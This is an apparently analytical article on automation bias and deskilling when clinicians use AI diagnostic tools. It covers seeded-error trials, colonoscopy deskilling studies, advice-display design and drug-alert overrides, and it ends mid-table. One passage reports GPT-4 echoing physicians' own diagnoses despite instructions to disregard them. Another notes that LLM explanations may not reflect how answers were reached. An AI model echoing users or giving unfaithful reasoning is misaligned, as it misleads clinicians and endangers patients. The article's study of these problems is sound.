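Figures on how much training clinicians receive are scarce. In one survey, 95% of UK GPs reported no professional training in generative AI, but this does not show how well hospitals train staff to use the diagnostic tools they buy.

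### Trained physicians who received flawed advice

Physicians can remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice even after a fairly long training course. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

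Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians gave three possible diagnoses for each case, the findings for and against each diagnosis, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

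| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the difference in reasoning scores. *NEJM AI* later published the trial.

The averages understate the loss in the flawed cases because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who did not consult it could not be misled by its advice, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

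However, the trial compared advice containing errors with error-free advice, and nobody worked without ChatGPT. The 14.0-point difference therefore cannot be divided into harm from wrong advice and loss of the help that right advice would have given. For example, if a physician would score 65% alone, 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, the difference between right and wrong advice would be 25 points, of which 20 would be lost help and only 5 would be harm.

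The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not fully protect these physicians but not whether training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to give right and flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians and compare the losses. Adding 44 untrained physicians might not be enough because, judging by the preprint's confidence interval, a trial of that size would reliably detect an effect only if training changed the loss by at least about 12 points. A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, included 72 physicians, but all of them had AI training as well.

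### A companion trial of access to an LLM

A companion trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a large benefit from LLM access among 58 trained physicians in Pakistan, who took part between December 2024 and May 2025. According to the registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the training was to last at least 10 hours and cover ChatGPT-4o, prompting and how to evaluate output.

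Physicians with access to the LLM had a mean reasoning score of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the LLM saved no measurable time.

The trial in Pakistan tested only access to an LLM, because both groups had taken the course. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. The training may not explain the difference between the results, because the two trials also used different models and different physicians. The physicians without an LLM scored far lower in Pakistan (42.6%, compared with a median of 74% in the earlier trial), so an LLM had much more room to help.

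The trained physicians who used the LLM still scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone. They gained roughly 70% of the LLM's advantage over conventional resources, whereas the physicians in the earlier trial gained about a tenth. Training might explain part of this difference, but only a trial that randomized the training could confirm it.

### Experiments that compared ways of training

Research on industrial automation offers a more direct test. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a complex simulated process while an automated system raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the system miss faults, while the researchers told the others only that failures might occur.

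Those who had experienced the misses monitored the alarms better afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as the other group did, and made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that a silent alarm did not mean all was well, without becoming more critical of the system in general.

This suggests that practising on cancers the software missed may not teach radiologists to question its false marks, and that training should include both kinds of error. But the experiment had only 24 participants and could easily have failed to detect a modest effect on commission errors. The participants were also running a simulated process, not diagnosing patients.

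A few failures may be enough to change people's behavior. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second, in *Misuse of automation*. The failures affected people more strongly than the aid's correct advice did. This is encouraging for training, which can include only a limited number of cases, but a trainee who has just watched a tool fail repeatedly may begin to reject its good advice.

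Warnings alone seem less effective, because the students in the prescribing experiment rarely looked up the unflagged dangerous medicine even though the researchers had told them always to double-check.

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is probably right if "prevented" means "eliminated", but Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that the right practice can still reduce omission errors.

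Evidence from clinicians gives some support to the more pessimistic view. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite receiving feedback after every case. Clinicians learn from such feedback that the tool is fallible, but not how to recognize its errors. A nurse who doesn't know the diagnosis has little to check the advice against, however many of the tool's errors she has seen. Training in the relevant medicine may therefore protect patients better than training about AI.

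In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, with the largest gains among those who had done worst alone. Every student had attended the lecture, so the results do not show whether it reduced the number whose accuracy worsened.

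Students in both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. Asking participants after a course whether they feel able to spot AI errors therefore gives little information about whether they can.

Longer studies can also rely on students' self-reports instead of testing their skills. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of AI-assisted rotations. The students reported their own AI literacy and critical thinking in surveys.

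### Whether regular use of AI weakens unaided skill

Clinicians can catch a tool's errors only if they can still do the task without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

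Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the roughly three months before and after the detector was introduced. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practiced for an average of nearly 28 years.

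| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' sex and whether they were 60 or older. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

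The detection rate with the software on is a reason for doubt. The researchers cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With that gain, the rate with AI would have been about 36% if the doctors' skill had not changed, and about 30% even if their unaided rate had fallen to 22.4%. The actual rate was 25.3%, lower than before the centers had AI. The software may have worked less well than in the trials, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

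The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and more of them were men. Men tend to have more adenomas and younger people fewer, so these changes would have opposite effects on the number of adenomas found. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI.

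The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while taking the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could have substantially affected detection. If doctors with more patients hurried, they would have found less whether or not they used AI.

The fall was largest at the two centers that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck and then returned to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). This suggests that the missing growths were mostly less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare for much certainty.

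In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to reading the result as a reason to give up AI. They distinguished automation bias in a single case from a gradual shift of effort, in which clinicians practise one task less because a tool does it reliably. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall. This shift is harmless until the tool fails or is unavailable. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

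A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

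| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the improvement remained once they stopped using it. They seem to have learned little from the software, so a hospital should not count time spent using a tool as training in the underlying skill.

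The trial does not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss.

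The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak. A temporary lapse among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI is more plausible, and it would matter to a hospital whose software sometimes goes down. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) supports this possibility with laboratory experiments outside medicine, in which people had trouble returning to manual work after using an automated aid.

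### A training plan with a test of error detection

A department could combine these kinds of training in a program of about a day, followed by regular unaided practice. The evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

| Part | What clinicians do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, one hour | Use the tool on good, poor and missing recordings | No direct test, but the Thai clinics show the need |
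| Known failures, one hour | Study the intended use, local predictive values and past errors | Weak, since warned students still rarely checked |
| Error practice, two hours | Answer 20 cases before seeing advice, then learn which advice was wrong | One small experiment outside medicine, for omission errors only |
| Test, three hours | Answer 30 new cases without feedback | Seeded errors can measure reliance, but no study supports a particular pass mark |
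| Unaided practice, all year | Do some work with the tool off | Expert proposals and one disputed study |

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, in which clinicians first make their own assessment and pause when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. Nobody has yet shown that this works. If the department tries it, the practice cases should include both false flags and missed flags, because learning about one may not carry over to the other.

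The test could include 10 cases with wrong advice and 20 with right advice. Most colleagues should be able to solve the 10 cases with wrong advice unaided, since otherwise a failure may reflect a gap in medical knowledge. Half of the 20 cases with right advice should be hard enough that many colleagues get them wrong alone. To pass, a clinician must correctly answer at least 8 of the 10 cases with wrong advice and at least 16 of the 20 with right advice. Someone who accepts all the tool's advice will fail the first condition, and someone who ignores it will probably fail the second. The department can also calculate RAIR and RSR from the recorded first answers.

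With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, a clinician who catches 90% of such errors in the long run will pass about 93% of the time, and one who catches half will pass only 5% of the time. But a clinician who catches 65%, roughly the rate at which physicians in the dermatology experiment kept their correct answers, has a 26% chance of passing, or 45% if allowed two attempts. Anyone who fails should practise again before taking a second test, which should preferably be longer. For errors that could kill a patient, the department may reasonably require clinicians to catch every one.

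As with any seeded test, a good result may not carry over to a long shift with a tool that rarely fails. No one knows how long the benefit of practice lasts, so repeating it annually is a guess.

A department can also test whether its training works, which the trial in Pakistan could not do. It can randomly split staff into two groups, train the first, and test everyone before training the second, which serves as the untrained comparison. With 20 clinicians in each group and 10 wrong recommendations per clinician, the smallest improvement it could detect would be about 13 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

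Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees in particular, so that they learn to search for polyps rather than for the software's marks. Radiologists can practise on archived scans without risk to patients, but switching AI off during live colonoscopies may lead doctors to miss more adenomas. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, switching it off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies means that about eight patients leave with an adenoma that the doctor would otherwise have found. The number would be smaller if the software improves detection less in routine practice than in trials, as several observational studies suggest.

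A department's audit needs about 800 unaided examinations in each period to reliably detect a fall like the one in Poland. With only 100 in each period, it could miss a 10-point fall in a single doctor's performance. The department should therefore pool its doctors' results and use archived cases with known answers to check individuals.

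## Choosing when and how advice is shown

The design of the display affects every case, whereas a clinician may forget training on a busy shift. A hospital can often choose whether advice appears before or after clinicians reach their own answer, whether they must ask for it, how many possible answers it contains, and what is shown with it. Each choice can make clinicians more or less likely to check the advice, and the options that encourage checking usually take more time.

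### Before or after the clinician answers

Late advice should protect better against the tool's misses, because a radiologist who has not yet seen the tool's marks has to search the whole image. Early advice can suggest a diagnosis that a doctor would not have considered, before the doctor settles on another.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomized 70 US physicians to see a customized GPT-4's assessment of a written case either before or after giving their own. The software could then show where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. Physicians had an hour for up to six cases.

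Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points). The second group had scored 75% before seeing the advice, though some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. They also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, but this difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians in the other group who had not fully followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it significant.

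These results favor showing the AI first, but mainly when the AI is better than the physicians. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial does not show which order helps physicians catch mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that early advice makes mistakes harder to catch. In the dermatology experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Even physicians did this, especially when an LLM's explanation came with the early recommendation. Answering first is only a partial safeguard. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, but when that advice was wrong, they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers.

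Two other studies found little sign that early advice does harm. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who used an LLM while working through a case did about as well as those who saw its output afterwards. Only three specialists used it during their reasoning, and their accuracy ranged from 45.1% to 59.8%, so differences in ability could have hidden any effect of timing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received an LLM's report before the visit. The researchers could distinguish these doctors' notes from other doctors' notes little better than by chance, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the report. But this comparison could miss a few cases in which a wrong suggestion changed the diagnosis.

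When AI advice is shown after the clinician has answered, the AI may repeat the clinician's answer if the software receives it. In 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined from their trial, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician entered them first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. GPT-4 sometimes repeated the physician's diagnoses even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could therefore mistake the AI's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

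A hospital can avoid this by having the software generate its answer from the case alone and hide it until the physician has answered. This adds no waiting time, because the software can run while the physician is thinking.

### On request or automatically

When a tool shows advice only on request, clinicians who do not ask for it lose no time to it and cannot be misled by it. However, a doctor who is wrong but confident has no reason to ask.

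Suppose a doctor makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and feels unsure in 300 cases, which include 140 of the errors. If reading the AI's advice takes 30 seconds per case, reading it every time takes 500 minutes, while asking for it only when unsure takes 150. But a doctor who asks only when unsure would get no advice on the other 60 errors. Showing advice automatically could catch some of those, though frequent interruptions can lead clinicians to ignore it.

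Some assistants listen to a consultation and give advice during it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 family physicians in Madrid. The physicians held 260 spoken consultations with an LLM that played the patient, using difficult cases chosen by the researchers. In 140 randomly selected consultations, the screen showed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, as well as suggested questions and examinations. After statistical adjustment, physicians included the right diagnosis in their final three in 74.6% of these consultations, compared with 62.3% of the others.

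The assistant also generated suggestions in the other 120 consultations but did not display them, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestions visible and 19 of 47 (40%) with them hidden. At the 40% rate seen with hidden suggestions, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, so counting all 29 as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate it. The remaining eight may include physicians who would otherwise have made a different mistake.

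The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8 (P = .09). In a preprint on the same number of consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues had reported a statistically significant effect (P = .02). The odds ratios were similar in the two versions (1.94 and 2.08), but the published analysis provides weaker evidence of an effect. The study therefore does not establish or rule out over-reliance on the assistant.

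Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is listed among the authors' affiliations and supplied the software license. To guard against biased scoring, three independent physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers published their data and code. A bigger concern is that physicians without the assistant could not look anything up. In a real clinic they could, so the assistant's benefit there would probably be smaller.

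Consultations took an average of 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant, which adds about 18 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 30 patients. The extra time may be worthwhile only for hard cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, physicians with the assistant did 7.7 percentage points worse than those without it, and in the hardest quarter they did 43.9 points better. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined difficulty by how well the unassisted physicians had done. If those physicians got a case right by luck, it would count as easy and make the assisted physicians look worse.

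### One answer or several

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found no safety benefit from showing clinicians a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer, even though a list reminds them of alternatives. The researchers randomized 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

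| Format of the advice | Wrong advice (of 20 cases) | Gain in accuracy over no LLM | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 7 | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

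The table counts a list as wrong if its first diagnosis was wrong. In three of the seven cases counted as wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, yet radiologists mostly gave the first one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

This is a reason to doubt that lists protect clinicians, but the percentages in the last column rest on only four to seven cases per format. GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format, so the list may have contained more tempting errors. The researchers also did not subtract the mistakes that radiologists would have shared with the AI without seeing its suggestions. The hidden suggestions in Madrid made that subtraction possible.

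The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also uncertain. It remained after adjusting statistically for whether the advice was right. But in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from more accurate advice rather than from radiologists checking the advice better.

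The single answer averaged 63 words, the step-by-step version 189 and the list 209. At 240 words a minute, they would take about 16, 47 and 52 seconds to read. The list, the longest of the three, had the smallest measured benefit.

Showing several options may work better than showing one when all of them are acceptable. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which physicians were more willing to change a patient's existing treatment when they saw several evidence-based alternatives than when they saw only one. A list of diagnoses is different because usually only one is right.

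### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation helps a clinician catch an error only if it contains something the clinician can check. Image tools often use a heatmap, a colored overlay on the areas that most influenced the model's output. But a clinician can't tell from a bright patch over a wrist whether the model correctly classified the bone as broken.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of image explanations in 2023. They asked clinicians in 13 US states to judge the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

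| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one. Explanations therefore reduced the harm by at most about a fifth, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased, so better-informed users might do better.

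Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested heatmaps separately from the AI's answer. In 2021, they asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the AI's yes-or-no answer and its confidence as a percentage.

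When the AI was right, average accuracy was 49.2% both before and after the heatmap, then rose to 62.6% after the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the answer. Overall, only the rise was statistically significant. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, from about 66% to 58%. It may have drawn attention away from the injury.

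Participants always saw the heatmap first, so some of the later improvement could have come from seeing the images again. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and 43% of participants viewed the images on a phone. A more accurate tool, used on a proper screen, could produce different results. Still, a hospital has little reason to spend radiologists' time on heatmaps unless its own test shows that they help.

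Written reasoning gives clinicians more to check. A radiologist, for example, can compare each step with the image. But the reasoning can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. The paper also warns that an LLM's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Clinicians should therefore treat the explanation as an argument to test, not as a record of what the model did. Citations that only appear to support the answer can mislead in the same way.

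### Confidence figures

A confidence percentage takes a second or two to read and could direct attention to doubtful cases. This works only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI missed an abnormality on one examination with 99.3% confidence.

AI output can also make clinicians more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's level of suspicion. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A resident who becomes more confident this way may be less likely to ask a colleague for help, even though no one has found new evidence in the image.

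Before a department displays an AI tool's confidence percentages, it can check them on archived cases. Of 100 answers given with 95% confidence, about five should be wrong. If 15 are wrong, the percentages are too high, and displaying them would discourage clinicians from checking answers that need it.

### A traffic light for LLM advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

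Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder of its general fallibility, and then a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the light's color. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

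The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signal made no difference when the advice was right, the gain in the three cases with flawed advice was about 15 points. That would be a large benefit for a signal that takes seconds to read, although checking the advice after a red light takes longer.

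However, the light may be less reliable for an LLM's own mistakes than for inserted ones. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 could detect an error that a researcher had added to its answer, but it might well give a high rating to an error of its own. The other two models may also make the same mistakes, since LLMs learn from much of the same text. Averaging can also hide a useful warning. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average 87% and produce an orange light, despite the one low rating.

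A wrongly green light resembles a missing drug alert, which led students in the prescribing experiment to check less than they did with no software running. It could be worse, because green actively reassures the physician. Suppose physicians catch 50% of wrong advice without a light, 70% when the light is red or orange, and 10% when it is green. If *g* is the share of wrong advice that gets a green light, the percentage they catch is

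70(1 − *g*) + 10*g* = 70 − 60*g*

With these invented figures, the light helps only if fewer than a third of the wrong recommendations are green. If 10% were green, physicians would catch 64% of the errors, but if 50% were green, they would catch only 40%, fewer than without a light. The overall gain of 7.6 points does not show how physicians responded to each color. A hospital should therefore collect the LLM's real mistakes and count how many the light marks green. It should also count the right answers it marks red, since those may lead physicians to reject good advice.

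The trial also cannot show which part of the signal worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw all of it. The benchmark figure alone might have made them more careful, the light might have produced the whole gain, or one part might have done harm that the other outweighed. To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups: one with the benchmark figure, one with the rating and light, one with both and one with neither. If each part contributed half of the 7.6 points, detecting its effect reliably would take roughly 400 physicians, judging by the trial's confidence interval. A fifth group with randomly colored lights would show whether physicians benefited from accurate warnings or just from a conspicuous reminder to think.

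### A choice for two tools

For a tool that marks possible cancers on mammograms, a sensible choice is to have the radiologist record a reading first and then show the marks automatically. Radiologists should not have to request the marks, because they are most useful when the radiologist has noticed nothing wrong. The display should show where each finding is, without a heatmap or percentage unless local tests support them. It should also show clearly when the software could not analyze an image, so that nobody mistakes a failed analysis for a normal result.

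Reading a case before seeing the AI's marks gives up some of the time that AI can save. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), pathologists took 17% less time with AI. If the same held for mammograms that normally take a minute each, 100 of them would take about 83 minutes with the marks visible from the start. Reading each one first and then spending ten seconds on the marks would take about 117 minutes, or 34 minutes more.

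The extra time could prevent some missed cancers. In the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment, readers' sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 32 percentage points lower with AI than without it. If a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and reading first fully restores readers' sensitivity, they would find about three more of those 100 cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, finding those three would take about 94 extra hours across nearly 17,000 examinations, or roughly 30 hours for each cancer. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one small experiment and an assumed reading time. A department with too few radiologists might reasonably decide to spend those hours on a second reader for selected patients instead.

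It is better for an LLM that suggests diagnoses to give advice on request, after the physician has entered a provisional diagnosis and the main reason for it. "No idea yet" should be an acceptable entry, so that a stuck physician can get help early. The software should send the LLM the case without the physician's diagnosis, then display one leading diagnosis with its reasoning, the findings that count against it and the source passages. The physician can open the alternatives with one click. The department should leave out the traffic light until it knows how often it is wrongly green.

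If the delay is similar to that in Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first will add about one to one and a half minutes per request, or up to 15 minutes a day for a physician who asks ten times. Physicians may also score slightly lower on average than if they saw a strong LLM's answer at once. The reason to accept these drawbacks is that an independent answer gives the physician something to compare with the LLM's answer when the LLM is wrong. Because the evidence for this is indirect, the department should run its seeded-error test with both orders. If physicians keep as many right answers when they see the advice first, the department should choose that order to save time.

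## When clinicians ignore correct advice

Training or displays that make clinicians more suspicious of a tool can protect patients from its wrong advice but also deprive them of its correct advice. Under-reliance is easiest to see in drug alerts, because prescribing software records every override, in which a clinician dismisses an alert and proceeds. The students in the prescribing experiment often obeyed false alerts, but practising clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see.

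### How often clinicians override drug alerts

The Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* describes a study of 3.5 million electronic prescriptions that 2,872 US clinicians wrote in the first nine months of 2006. Of these prescriptions, 6.6% triggered an alert, nearly always for an interaction with a drug the patient was already taking. Clinicians overrode more than 90% of the interaction alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts. They typically overrode even high-severity interaction alerts when the two drugs were a common combination for a particular disease.

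Volume alone is unlikely to explain the overrides, although the study attributed them to the "sheer volume" of alerts. The 2,872 clinicians received 233,537 alerts, an average of about 81 each, or two a week. Many of the alerts probably contained nothing useful to clinicians.

Override rates are still high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

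Estimates of how many alert overrides are appropriate vary so much that an average would mean little. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 articles, in which the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts and from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers overridden alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Of the other 158 overrides, 45 exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure and 26 to heart damage. The researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the figures may not apply to their colleagues.

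Clinicians may also override an alert because they want to check the reading behind it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement. But stated reasons are weak evidence. Physicians at Masud and colleagues' hospital reported that they often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

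### Why a high override rate does not prove error

Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, of which five are important. The table shows four ways the doctor might respond.

| Doctor's behavior | Important alerts heeded | Unimportant alerts heeded | Override rate | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% | 100% |
| Heeds five alerts, all unimportant | 0 of 5 | 5 of 95 | 95% | 95% |
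| Dismisses everything unread | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 100% | 95% |
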